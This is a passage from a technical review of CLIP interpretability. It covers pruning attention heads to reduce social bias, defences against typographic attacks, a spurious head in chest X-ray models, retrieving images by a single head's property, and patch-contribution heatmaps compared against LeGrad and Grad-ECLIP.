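The heads with the clearest descriptions might be the most useful to CLIP and also the most biased. *Pruning the Paradox*, an ICML workshop paper, tests this with the Concept Consistency Score. ChatGPT gives each head a label, and the score is the number of the head's top five TextSpan descriptions that three language models all judge to fit that label. For example, L23.H11 in a ViT-L/14 is labelled "People", and its descriptions are of siblings, a young person, three people, a woman and a man. All five fit, so the head scores 5. One of the researchers checked 100 descriptions by hand and largely agreed with the language models (Cohen's kappa above 0.8).

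The researchers switched off every head with a score of 5 by setting its attention weights to zero, then did the same to the heads that scored 0 or 1 for comparison. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, fell from 68.2% to 51.7% without the high-scoring heads and to 65.4% without the low-scoring ones. This model has ten high-scoring heads and four low-scoring ones among the 48 tested, so a fairer control removed the same number of random heads from outside the high-scoring group. Accuracy again fell much less. Larger models lost less accuracy when their high-scoring heads were removed. For example, the version of ViT-L/14 trained on the public LAION collection dropped from 83.4% to 80.1%.

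The evidence on social bias is weaker. The researchers searched FairFace for 104 occupations, using neutral prompts such as "A photo of biologist", and computed MaxSkew for the top 900 results before and after removing the high-scoring heads:

| Model | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (OpenAI) | 61.8 → 60.5 | 41.2 → 41.1 |
| ViT-B/32 (DataComp) | 49.2 → 48.3 | 21.4 → 21.0 |
| ViT-B/16 (OpenAI) | 64.6 → 55.6 | 40.2 → 38.2 |
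| ViT-B/16 (LAION) | 59.2 → 56.7 | 43.6 → 43.1 |
| ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 59.3 → 59.8 | 34.7 → 32.2 |
| ViT-L/14 (LAION) | 61.9 → 55.6 | 43.0 → 39.2 |

The skew fell in 11 of the 12 cases, although gender skew never fell by more than four points. On SocialCounterfactuals, a second set of images, gender skew fell from 4.05 to 1.22 in ViT-B/32 but rose from 0.81 to 2.03 in ViT-B/16.

*Pruning the Paradox* calls the high-scoring heads "the primary contributors to social bias". The figures don't establish this, because the bias test has no control that removes random heads. Removing many important heads makes CLIP's search results less accurate, and results that are closer to random are closer to FairFace's balanced mix of people. Skew could therefore fall even if the heads had nothing to do with stereotypes. Each group of ten or twenty heads also includes colour, location and animal heads, and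 the researchers did not test the people heads separately. The results do support a warning that removing heads in bulk greatly reduces accuracy for a small reduction in bias.

### Typographic attacks

A typographic attack misleads CLIP with words in the image, such as a note with the word "Goose" on a picture of a cat. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) credits Goh and colleagues with first describing the effect in 2021. It also cites SCAM, a test of 99 vision-language models in which such attacks reduced accuracy by 26% on average.

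Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, defend CLIP by switching off the heads that pass written text to the class token. They first trained simple classifiers on the class token after each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the written word appeared suddenly in the second half of the network. They then placed text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and scored each head by the share of its attention to the image patches that fell on the text:

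$$T^{l,h}=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{i\in \text{text}(x)}\alpha_i^{l,h}(x)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i^{l,h}(x)}$$

where $x$ runs over the photographs and $\alpha_i^{l,h}(x)$ is the weight that the class token gives to patch $i$.

The score only determines the order in which Dyslexify tests the heads. Starting with the highest-scoring head, the method switches off one more head at each step and measures accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and on a copy of it with a wrong class name written on each image. It skips the head if accuracy on the images with wrong names doesn't improve. It stops when accuracy on the clean images has fallen by one percentage point, or after ten skips in a row. To switch off a head, Dyslexify sets what the head adds to the class token to zero during the forward pass, and leaves what it adds to the patch tokens unchanged.

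The table gives results in per cent. For the "text blurred" column, a text detector finds the words and blurs them before the image is given to the unedited model. The last column shows how well the model can pick the word shown in an image from a short list.

| Model | Heads removed | Attacked images | Attacked images, text blurred | Clean images | Reading words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 46.9 → 66.8 | 68.5 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 55.5 → 25.0 |
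| ViT-L | 29 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 75.1 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 65.8 → 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 80.0 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 63.5 → 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 29 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 79.6 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 65.1 → 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 61.9 → 78.6 | 80.8 | 85.1 → 84.7 | 74.8 → 54.5 |

The edit recovers between 60% and 73% of the accuracy lost to the attack. On RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs with real handwritten notes, it also raised ViT-L's accuracy from 54.4% to 71.0%. The edit reduces accuracy on clean images more outside ImageNet, and ViT-L lost 1.7 points on aircraft types. The main drawback is a reduced ability to read text, which Hufe and colleagues measured directly. Their edited models suit applications where misleading text is a greater risk than missing text, such as diagnosis from photographs of skin. In a CLIP model for skin lesions, an attack reduced accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to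 62.1%, and the edit raised it to 81.4%.

Blurring the text works better than the edit in all five models, by 1.7 to 10.8 points, with almost no effect on clean images. It requires running a text detector on every image, whereas Hufe and colleagues change the model once. If running the detector is practical, blurring the text and leaving the model intact is probably better.

The edit also does not protect systems that read the patch tokens directly, as many vision-language models do. For these, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, set the whole output of the selected heads to zero. They report better answers to questions about images with misleading text. They choose heads by what the attended patches contribute as well as by attention. For a direction $u$ in the head's output space, the score of patch $j$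 is

$$\alpha_j\,(V_j-F)$$

where $V_j$ is the strength of $u$ in the value vector of patch $j$, and $F$ is the attention-weighted average of this strength over all tokens. A patch with a lot of attention scores zero if it carries no more of $u$ than the average. Liu and colleagues sample many random directions for each head instead of training a model to find meaningful ones, and select heads whose scores concentrate on the text.

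Another way to limit the loss of accuracy on ordinary images is to switch the heads off only when an image contains text. In ViT-B, the head with the highest attention score, L6.H5, attends more to the patches when there is text, and Hufe and colleagues could tell attacked from clean images fairly well from this attention alone (an area under the ROC curve of 0.887, where 0.5 is chance). Many of the clean images with high values contained watermarks or copyright notices. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) use the size of a head's output in a similar way. They measure its mean and standard deviation on images without text, and suppress the head only if its output on a new image exceeds the mean by more than a set number of standard deviations. Without this condition, their method improves accuracy under attack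 by up to 46.9% and lowers accuracy on ordinary images by up to 1%. They report that the conditional version loses almost no accuracy on clean images.

### A head that attends to X-ray annotations

Hufe and colleagues used attention scores to find heads that matter, but the scores were a poor guide in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, where removing the head L8.H10 did not significantly change the chest X-ray diagnoses. The model is a ViT-B/16 that Google trained on ImageNet, not a CLIP model. The head favoured a corner with a printed annotation over the lungs in 123 of 200 X-rays. In those 123, it gave each corner patch an average of 1.6% of its attention, compared with 0.5% for an even spread. In one extreme case, it put 34.6% of its attention on a single annotated corner patch, 68 times an even share.

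When the researchers painted over the corner with realistic tissue, attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in the 123 affected images and hardly changed in the others. Removing the head from a classifier trained to diagnose chest X-rays changed the diagnosis for 4.9% of the affected images and 5.2% of the others, so the effect was not specific to the annotations. The same was true of a second classifier. Removing two more heads from the first classifier changed the diagnosis for 9.8% of the affected images and 11.7% of the others.

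The researchers conclude that many components must store the annotation information redundantly. Self-repair by later layers could also explain the result, or the head may not affect the diagnosis. An attention weight determines how much of a patch's value vector the head passes on, but does not indicate what that vector contains or whether the final classifier uses it. Under the score by Liu and colleagues, a patch with 34.6% of the attention contributes nothing if its value vector carries no more of the relevant direction than the average token's.

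The experiment does not show which of these explanations is correct. The researchers measured the head's attention in the original model and in versions they fine-tuned themselves, but report no measurements for the two classifiers from which they removed it. They chose the two additional heads because their attention was narrowly focused, but did not show that these heads read annotations. Removing L8.H10 changed only ten of the 200 diagnoses, too few to detect a modest difference between the groups.

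The test images also differ from those in Dyslexify, where Hufe and colleagues wrote a wrong class name on every attacked image, so a head that passed on the text caused an error they could count. The X-ray researchers counted how many diagnoses changed but did not check whether they became more or less accurate, and they did not use images in which the annotation pointed to the wrong disease. If the annotation and the lungs suggest the same diagnosis, removing the head that reads the annotation may change nothing, even if the model relies on the annotation. A stronger test would move the annotations typical of one hospital onto X-rays from another and measure how many errors disappear when the head is removed.

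## Retrieving images by one property

A user can also keep one head's contribution and ignore the rest of the embedding. This makes it possible to search an image collection by a single property, such as colour. For a query image $I$ and head $h$ in layer $l$, Gandelsman and colleagues score every other image $I'$ by the inner product of the two head contributions,

$$s^{l,h}(I,I')=\langle c_{\text{head}}^{l,h}(I),\;c_{\text{head}}^{l,h}(I')\rangle$$

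and return the images with the highest scores. They choose the head by its TextSpan descriptions. The method needs no training, and the network processes each image only once.

An ordinary image search compares whole embeddings, so subject, setting, colours and style all affect the score. Each embedding is a sum of parts, and the inner product of two embeddings is the sum of the inner products between every part of one and every part of the other. Ranking by one head uses only one term of this sum.

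A text query such as "a red object" names the property, but CLIP compares the text with the whole image embedding. *Highlighting What Matters* (2025) tested text queries about eight types of attribute. CLIP's ViT-L/14 ranked the right image first for 90.9% of the queries on the easiest type and 3.5% on the two hardest. When a query concerned a minor element, such as a car in the background, CLIP tended to rank images higher if their main subject was something similar, such as a motorcycle or a train. An image query also works for properties that are hard to put into words, such as a particular mix of colours.

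Head-based search takes more storage than search with the whole embedding, because the 64 late heads of ViT-L/14 produce 64 vectors of 768 numbers for each image instead of one. But each head can write along only 64 directions, so 64 numbers describe its contribution, apart from its share of the normalisation term. Storing all the late heads this way takes about 4,100 numbers per image, a little over five times as many as the embedding.

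### Pictures without a score

For one query image, Gandelsman and colleagues found that a colour head returned images of black-and-white objects and a counting head returned images with two objects. Their evidence is only example pictures, each shown with its top four neighbours for a few heads. They give no score for how often the returned images share the property.

*Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* introduced CLIP-InterpreT, a tool that runs this kind of search on six CLIP models. It can also combine all the heads with the same label and rank images by the cosine similarity of the combined vectors. Given a picture of a tiger, the colour heads returned four images containing orange, black and green. Given a picture of the Taj Mahal, a "style" head returned buildings with similar architecture. The paper reports no score for these examples either.

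Retrieved images are weak evidence that a search has isolated one property, such as colour, when that property usually occurs with the subject. If the query is a picture of a tiger, a search by whole embedding would probably return other tigers, which are also orange and black. A convincing test needs images in which colour and subject vary independently, and a count of how many results match the query in colour and how many match in subject.

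### A worked example

Suppose the query is a photograph of two red apples. In this example, with invented numbers, the colour head contributes (0.9, 0.1) for red and green, and the counting head contributes (0.1, 0.9) for one object and two objects.

| Image | Colour head | Counting head | Score by colour | Score by count | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One red car | (0.8, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
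| Two green pears | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Two brown shoes | (0.5, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.7) | 0.48 | 0.64 | 1.12 |

The colour head ranks the car first and the pears last, and the counting head does the opposite. If the embedding consisted of only these two contributions, at right angles to each other, the shoes would come first, because they match the query fairly well in both colour and number. Dividing by the lengths of the embeddings would not change this.

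### What the average contribution does to the ranking

A head usually adds something to every image, whatever the image contains. Write its contribution as $c(I)=m+d(I)$, where $m$ is the average over a collection and $d(I)$ is the image's deviation from it. The score then has four terms:

$$\langle c(I),c(I')\rangle=\langle m,m\rangle+\langle m,d(I)\rangle+\langle m,d(I')\rangle+\langle d(I),d(I')\rangle$$

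For a given query, the first two terms are the same for every candidate. The third depends only on the candidate, so it has the same effect on an image's score for every query. Only the last term compares how the two images differ from the average. TextSpan chooses descriptions by how a head's contributions vary, so a label such as "colours" describes $d$ and may have little to do with $m$. If $m$ is large compared with the deviations, the ranking can depend mostly on something the label does not describe.

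Suppose a colour head has an average contribution of (1.0, 1.0), and its contribution for the query image, a dull red brick wall, is (1.2, 0.9). Centring subtracts the average from the contributions for the query and the candidate image before comparing them.

| Image | Contribution | Inner product | Cosine | Centred inner product | Centred cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark red car | (1.3, 0.8) | 2.28 | 0.996 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
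| Bright orange pumpkin | (2.0, 1.5) | 3.75 | 1.000 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

The wall and the car both have more red and less green than average, whereas the pumpkin has more of both. Even so, the plain inner product ranks the pumpkin above the car because the pumpkin's contribution is large. The wall's score with itself is only 2.25, which is lower than its score with the pumpkin. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length, but the pumpkin still ranks above the car because the average makes all the vectors point in nearly the same direction. Centring alone also leaves the pumpkin ahead because its deviation from the average is large. Only centred cosine similarity, which removes the effects of both the average and length, ranks the car first.

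The centred cosine ignores the size of the deviation, so an image with almost no distinctive colour can get a high score from a tiny, mostly random deviation. The average also depends on the collection, as it does in mean-ablation.

Gandelsman and colleagues rank images by the plain inner product, and CLIP-InterpreT ranks them by cosine similarity without centring. Neither compares its rankings with centred ones, so it is unclear how much subtracting the average would change their examples.

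### Scoring heads for a property

In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi score every component on every property instead of using one-word labels. The components are attention heads and MLP blocks from CLIP and five vision transformers without text encoders (DeiT, DINO, DINOv2, Swin and MaxViT). To compare the five models' components with text, they train linear maps that project each component's contribution into CLIP's embedding space while roughly preserving lengths and angles.

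They describe each property with a few phrases. For location, these are "sea", "beach", "forest", "desert", "city", "sky" and "marsh". They turn the phrases' text embeddings into a set $B$ of perpendicular directions and compute

$$r_{i,p}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\mathrm{corr}\big(\langle c_i,b\rangle,\;\langle z,b\rangle\big)$$

where $c_i$ is the contribution of component $i$, $z$ is the sum of all contributions, and the correlation runs over the images of ImageNet's validation set. A component scores highly for location if its values along these directions rise and fall with those of the whole representation.

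To find images that share one property with a reference image, Balasubramanian and colleagues rank each component by the gap between its score for that property and its highest score for any other. This favours components that are specific to the property. A component that scores 0.7 for colour and 0.6 for texture ranks below one that scores 0.5 for colour and 0.1 for texture. They then add the contributions of the top $k$ components and compare images by cosine similarity. For a handbag with a leopard print, the "pattern" components returned leopards and the "fabric" components returned other glossy bags. The evidence is again example images, and the researchers tuned $k$ separately for each image so that the results were neither unrelated to the reference nor similar to it in every way. The value of $k$ was about three for most models and about nine for Swin and MaxViT.

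They did evaluate the scores numerically. For each property, they ranked the components by score and by how closely each component's similarity to the phrases followed that of CLIP's complete image embedding. The rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.68 for DeiT, 0.70 for DINOv2, 0.72 for DINO, 0.80 for Swin and 0.85 for MaxViT. Location and animals had the highest values in every model, and shape in DINOv2 had the lowest, at 0.51.

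This is partly a consistency check, because both rankings place components higher when they agree with the whole representation, and the linear maps were trained to make that representation match CLIP's. Neither ranking uses human judgements of whether two images share a colour or shape. The comparison also leaves out CLIP's own heads.

Their test on Waterbirds is more independent. They rebuilt the dataset without background photographs that already contained birds, and replaced the ten components most specific to location rather than birds with their averages. In CLIP's ViT-B/16, worst-group accuracy rose from 50.7% to 74.4%. This is a larger gain than either study of hand-labelled place heads found for a model of this size, although the images differ. The losses were also larger, with accuracy falling from 92.0% to 81.4% on waterbirds on water and from 94.8% to 85.7% on landbirds on land.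 The scores can therefore be used to find components that carry location, but location may be one of the easiest properties to find.

### Benchmarks and trained methods

GeneCIS is a benchmark for similarity under a condition. *MagicLens* (2024) describes each query as an image and a keyword, which the model uses to find the matching image in a set that averages 13.8 images. In two of the four sub-tasks, the match shares an attribute or an object with the query image. In the other two, the match must differ from the query image in a particular way, such as showing a similar scene with cars added. Head-based search suits only the first kind of sub-task because it cannot express a desired difference.

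None of the three works that retrieve images with head contributions reports GeneCIS results. The table gives the percentage of queries for which the right image is among the top one, two and three results, for the sub-tasks where the images share something. The CLIP columns come from *Training-free Conditional Image Embedding Framework Leveraging Large Vision Language Models* (2025) and the last column from *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026).

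| What the images share | Results counted | CLIP with the query image alone | CLIP with image and keyword averaged | Method trained by the GeneCIS researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Top one | 17.7 | 15.6 | 19.0 |
| Attribute | Top two | 30.9 | 26.3 | 31.0 |
| Attribute | Top three | 41.9 | 37.1 | 41.5 |
| Object | Top one | 9.3 | 10.8 | 14.7 |
| Object | Top two | 18.2 | 21.0 | 25.9 |
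| Object | Top three | 26.2 | 31.2 | 36.1 |

For attributes, the trained method is only 1.3 points better than plain CLIP on the top result and slightly worse on the top three, so a head-based search would need to improve on CLIP only a little to match it. For objects, the gap on the top result is 5.4 points. The two papers may have used different versions of CLIP, so small differences mean little. A newer embedding, from *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, beats the GeneCIS method in both sub-tasks without training on the benchmark, though it builds on a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B.

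Other methods project the whole embedding onto selected directions. *CLAY* (2026) uses singular value decomposition to find the directions spanned by text embeddings for a condition, projects image embeddings onto them, and compares the results by cosine similarity. It measures the embeddings relative to a reference point, which resembles centring. *Controlling Embedding Spaces with Text-Conditioned Transformations* (2026) learns a projection for each attribute. Retrieval by that attribute was far better with the projected embedding than with the raw one, and collapsed when it used only the part that the projection removed.

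These results suggest that a property can occupy a few directions of the embedding even if many heads write to them. Projecting the whole embedding onto these directions collects the information from every head, whereas searching by one head misses what the others contribute. But the projection also keeps any unrelated information that lies along the same directions.

*Prompt-Guided Attention Head Selection for Focus-Oriented Image Retrieval* (2025) selects heads without retraining, based on the object the user is interested in. It would help someone find more pictures of one item in a crowded scene, but it does not address searches by colour or texture.

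### Missing, shared and mixed properties

Some properties, such as size, have no dedicated head. In ViT-L/14, the top five descriptions of L21.H5 include "A photograph of a big object", but also typographic patterns and a reflective landscape. Those of L20.H2 include "A photograph of a small object", but also a police car, Laos and a desert sandstorm. Searching by either head would probably not sort images by size.

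Other properties, such as colour, are shared among heads. The colour heads of ViT-L/14 seem to specialise in different colours. The top descriptions of L21.H0 and L22.H11 are mostly of black and white, grey and sepia, while those of L21.H9 and L22.H10 are mostly of blue, purple, pink, orange, yellow and green. A search using L22.H11 might separate old photographs from modern ones but confuse purple with blue.

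Adding the contributions of several heads covers more of the property but brings in new terms. For two heads,

$$\langle c_1+c_2,\;c_1'+c_2'\rangle=\langle c_1,c_1'\rangle+\langle c_2,c_2'\rangle+\langle c_1,c_2'\rangle+\langle c_2,c_1'\rangle$$

where the prime marks the candidate image. The last two terms compare one head's contribution for the query with the other head's contribution for the candidate. They help if both heads write "red" in the same direction, and add noise otherwise. Adding the two heads' separate scores avoids these terms, but in both cases the head with the larger contributions dominates.

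*Pruning the Paradox* measured how much of CLIP's information about a property is in the heads labelled with that property. Switching off the location heads in OpenAI's ViT-B/16 lowered its accuracy at identifying a photograph's country, among 211 countries and territories, from 22.8% to 14.1%. Switching off heads for unrelated concepts had little effect. Without the location heads, the model was still about 30 times as accurate as guessing, so a search using only those heads would miss a good deal of what CLIP encodes about places.

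Heads that mix properties cause a different kind of error. A search by the "counting" head, which seems to respond to written numerals too, could return a picture of the numeral 3 for a photograph of three friends. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DeAR*, measure such mixing in ViT-B/16 with what they call Concept Entropy. They sort a head's descriptions into groups such as colour, shape and texture, and compute

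$$H=-\sum_j P_j\log_2 P_j$$

where $P_j$ is the share of descriptions in group $j$. A head with only colour descriptions scores 0, and one split evenly between colour and texture scores 1. Ma and colleagues also search images by attribute, but they use features from extra tokens that they trained, and present the results only as pictures.

Estimates of how many heads have a clear property vary widely. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* reports a check by hand of whether at least three of a head's five descriptions fit its label. They did for 16.6% of the late heads in the LAION-trained ViT-B/16 and 56.2% in the LAION-trained ViT-L/14. *Pruning the Paradox* used three language models to make the same kind of judgement, and its shares for the same two CLIP models add up to 77.1% and 84.4%. The labels and descriptions may have differed between the two studies,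 but a gap of about 60 points for ViT-B/16 means that a label alone is a poor reason to trust a head for image search.

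## Heatmaps and object masks from patch contributions

The inner products of patch contributions with a text embedding form a heatmap, which shows how much each position in the image adds directly to CLIP's score for the text. Gandelsman and colleagues used these heatmaps to cut objects out of photographs without training on masks.

### From contributions to a mask

The procedure needs an image and the name of the object in it:

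1. Run the image encoder once and add up each patch's contributions over all layers and heads. For ViT-L/14 this gives 256 vectors, one for each cell of a 16 by 16 grid. Leave out the class token's contribution to itself, which hardly affects accuracy.
2. Put the object's name into a sentence such as "An image of a dog" and compute its text embedding.
3. Take the inner product of each patch contribution with the text embedding.
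4. Repeat this for all 1,000 ImageNet class names, average the 1,000 heatmaps, and subtract the average from the heatmap for the object.
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and mark every pixel whose score is above a threshold.

If $t$ is the text embedding of the object and $\bar t$ is the average of the class embeddings $t_k$, steps 3 and 4 give patch $i$ the score

$$\langle c_{\text{patch}}^{i},t\rangle-\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{k=1}^{1000}\langle c_{\text{patch}}^{i},t_k\rangle=\langle c_{\text{patch}}^{i},\,t-\bar t\rangle$$

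Subtracting the average heatmap is therefore the same as subtracting the average class embedding from the text embedding. Gandelsman and colleagues describe this step as removing bias terms. The embeddings of "An image of a dog" and "An image of a toaster" presumably have a lot in common, since both sentences describe a picture of one thing. A patch whose contribution points in this shared direction scores highly for every class, whatever it contains. In the following example, with invented numbers, a patch of sky is of this kind:

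| Patch | Score for "dog" | Average over all classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 0.9 | 0.3 | +0.6 |
| Dog's leg | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| Grass | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Sky | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.1 |

The sky has a higher raw score than the dog's leg, so no threshold on the raw scores separates the dog from its surroundings. After the subtraction, any threshold between −0.1 and +0.2 separates them.

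The average embedding depends on the list of classes. More than a hundred ImageNet classes are dog breeds, so it probably leans towards dogs, and subtracting it also removes some real evidence for a dog. A user with a different kind of image could average over other class names, since the step requires only text.

### Heatmaps for two texts or one head

The difference between the heatmaps of two texts $a$ and $b$ shows which parts of an image favour one over the other. Patch $i$ has the score $\langle c_{\text{patch}}^{i},\,t_a-t_b\rangle$. Whatever the two texts have in common cancels out, so there is no need to subtract an average. In Gandelsman and colleagues' examples, the highlighted areas are those that only one of the texts mentions.

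This variant is best for studying classification errors. The scores summed over all patches give nearly all of attention's direct contribution to the difference between the two class scores, before CLIP divides by the lengths of the embeddings. If CLIP calls a landbird a waterbird, the difference map for "waterbird" and "landbird" shows which positions favoured the wrong answer. A map for "waterbird" alone also includes evidence that counts equally for both classes, such as feathers.

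A heatmap for a single head uses only that head's contribution from each patch. For each head and image, Gandelsman and colleagues drew one map for the TextSpan description that best matched the head's contribution and one for the description that matched it least. For a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, the best match for the geolocation head L22.H13 was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the highest scores in that map were on the tower.

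These maps can help check a head's label. If the map for "An isosceles triangle" highlighted empty wall instead of the triangles, the label "shapes" would be doubtful. The published examples match their labels, but they are a small selection and are presented without a score.

### Results on ImageNet-Segmentation

ImageNet-Segmentation contains 4,276 images from ImageNet's validation set with hand-drawn object outlines. Each method receives the correct class name, so it only has to separate the object from everything else. This is easier than labelling every pixel with one of many classes.

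The test has three measures. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels correctly labeled as object or background. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is the overlap of the predicted and true regions divided by their union, calculated separately for the object and the background and then averaged. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how consistently object pixels score higher than background pixels, so it does not depend on a single threshold.

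In 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues compared their masks with those from several older methods. Raw attention uses the class token's attention weights and ignores the text. GradCAM weights the network's features by gradients, which measure how strongly the class score responds to small changes in those features. A method by Chefer and colleagues (2021) combines gradients with attention.

Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, repeated the test for the patch-contribution map and added their own method. LeGrad compares the average of a layer's tokens with the text and computes how much this score would change if each attention weight increased. It sets negative values to zero and averages the rest over heads, tokens and layers. All figures are percentages:

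| Method | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 65.67 | 43.83 | 76.05 |
| GradCAM | 70.27 | 44.50 | 70.30 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 69.21 | 47.47 | 78.29 |
| Patch contributions, 2023 | 75.21 | 54.50 | 81.61 |
| Patch contributions, 2024 re-run | 73.01 | 40.26 | 81.40 |
| LeGrad | 77.52 | 58.66 | 82.49 |

In 2023, the patch-contribution map scored highest on all three measures. It led by 4.9 to 7.0 points on pixel accuracy and mIoU, which depend on a threshold, and by 3.3 points on mAP. In 2024, LeGrad beat those scores by 2.3 points on pixel accuracy, 4.2 on mIoU and 0.9 on mAP.

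The lead over the re-run is much larger, at 18.4 points in mIoU, but it probably exaggerates the difference between the methods. In the re-run, the patch-contribution map's mIoU fell by 14.2 points, but its mAP fell by only 0.2. The map therefore ranked the pixels almost as well as before, and the threshold probably put the edge of the mask in the wrong place. Bousselham and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for every heatmap. If they first rescaled the maps to run from 0 to 1, as they do for their own, a single patch with an extreme score could push the rest of the object below 0.5.

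Masks that are too small would also explain why pixel accuracy fell so little. Suppose an object covers 30% of an image and the mask covers only a third of the object and nothing else. Pixel accuracy is then 80%, and mIoU is 56%. A mask that covers the whole object and an extra 20% of the image has the same pixel accuracy but an mIoU of 66%.

Except for the patch-contribution map, the older methods have the same figures in both papers, so Bousselham and colleagues presumably took those figures from the 2023 table. If so, the patch-contribution map is the only older method they measured again, and its new mIoU is not comparable with the others' old ones.

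### Other comparisons since 2023

The choice of threshold may also affect the results on OpenImagesV7, a collection in which annotators marked single points as inside or outside an object. Bousselham and colleagues used 36,702 of its images with 5,827 different class labels, and again a threshold of 0.5. A point-based version of mIoU gave the following results, in per cent:

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
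|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.94 | 1.60 | 0.85 |
| Patch contributions | 9.44 | 21.73 | 23.74 |
| LeGrad | 48.38 | 47.69 | 46.51 |

The patch-contribution map came second for all three models, but LeGrad scored two to five times as high. Poor thresholds could explain part of this gap, and comparing each method at its best threshold would show how much. Whatever the cause, the gap matters to anyone who wants a mask from a fixed threshold.

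Other tests do not need a mask. Bousselham and colleagues erased pixels in the order of their heatmap scores and measured the area under the curve of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet. If a heatmap ranks the pixels well, erasing the highest-scoring ones first should reduce accuracy quickly, and erasing the lowest-scoring ones first should reduce it slowly. For ViT-L/14 and maps of the predicted class, the results were:

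| Method | Highest scores erased first (lower is better) | Lowest scores erased first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 23.49 | 47.14 |
| CheferCAM | 20.67 | 49.69 |
| Patch contributions | 16.77 | 53.17 |
| LeGrad | 15.98 | 53.11 |

CheferCAM is another name for the gradient and attention method by Chefer and colleagues. LeGrad beat the patch-contribution map in all eight comparisons (four model sizes, each with maps for the predicted and the correct class) when the highest-scoring regions were erased first. The patch-contribution map did better in seven of the eight when the lowest-scoring regions were erased first, although Bousselham and colleagues describe LeGrad as slightly better there. The differences were always below one point, so by this measure the two methods rank image regions about equally well.

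LeGrad is also faster than patch contributions, processing 96 images per second in ViT-B/16 compared with 3.8. Patch contributions would probably compare better on speed when a user wants heatmaps for several texts on the same image. Once the contributions are stored, each new text requires only new inner products, whereas LeGrad has to compute new gradients.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from a similar sum in *Grad-ECLIP*, but they did not test the patch-contribution map. They write the score as a sum over layers and split the last layer's part by patch. The exact split would weight each patch by its attention, but they found these weights so concentrated on a few patches that the heatmap looked like raw attention. They therefore replace the weights with the similarity between the class token's query and each patch's key, rescaled from 0 to 1, so the map no longer adds up to the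 score.

Grad-ECLIP's localisation results are not comparable with the table above because they come from ImageNet-S, a larger set of 12,419 images. Raw attention, for example, had a pixel accuracy of 2.8% on ImageNet-S and 65.7% on ImageNet-Segmentation. So there is no direct evidence on whether Grad-ECLIP or the patch-contribution map is better.

### What a heatmap shows about the model

A mask that fits the object well does not show that CLIP used the object. If CLIP recognises a duck from the pond around it, an accurate heatmap should highlight the pond and would score badly on ImageNet-Segmentation. Zhao and colleagues make a similar distinction, and their results support it. CLIPSurgery, which changes CLIP's structure to produce better heatmaps, fitted the object outlines better than Grad-ECLIP (an average IoU of 0.347, compared with 0.287). But the pixels Grad-ECLIP highlighted mattered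 more to CLIP, since deleting them lowered its accuracy more (an area under the accuracy curve of 0.246, compared with 0.312 for CLIPSurgery).

The patch-contribution map has a further limitation: it cannot separate what a patch shows from what its token has taken in from the rest of the image. The following example, with invented numbers, splits the difference between the "waterbird" and "landbird" scores for a landbird in front of a lake:

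| Position | Evidence from the bird's pixels | Evidence from the lake's pixels | Score in the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird patches | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Lake patches | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Total | −0.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 (wrong) |

The lake caused the error, but a user would conclude that CLIP mistook the bird for a waterbird, because three quarters of the evidence for "waterbird" comes from the bird's position. Earlier layers had copied information about the lake into the bird tokens, and the late heads read it from there. Replacing the lake with a meadow that favours neither class would lower the score to −0.2 and correct the answer.

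Background patches can also contribute evidence about the object if their tokens carry information about the whole image. Bousselham and colleagues observe that CLIP's attention often concentrates on a few background patches, whatever the text.

The ImageNet-Segmentation results suggest that this mixing is limited in ordinary photographs, since the highest scores for a class name usually fall on the object. They do not show how much background information has reached the object's patches, which is what matters for spurious cues. Measuring this requires changing or blocking part of the image and checking how the score changes.

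### Cluster-based Concept Importance

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2026), in *Concept Regions Matter*, a paper at the CVPR conference, block groups of patches. Their method, Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), sorts the patch outputs, the final states of the patch tokens, into seven clusters of similar vectors. One cluster might cover the bird, another the water and a third the sky. CCI then prevents CLIP from attending to one cluster at a time and measures how far the similarity between image and text falls. If $s$ is the original similarity and $s_k$ is the similarity without cluster $k$, every patch in the cluster gets the weight

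$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{7}(s-s_j)}$$

A cluster that lowers the similarity has a negative weight. The weights become unstable if the positive and negative changes nearly cancel, because the denominator is then close to zero.

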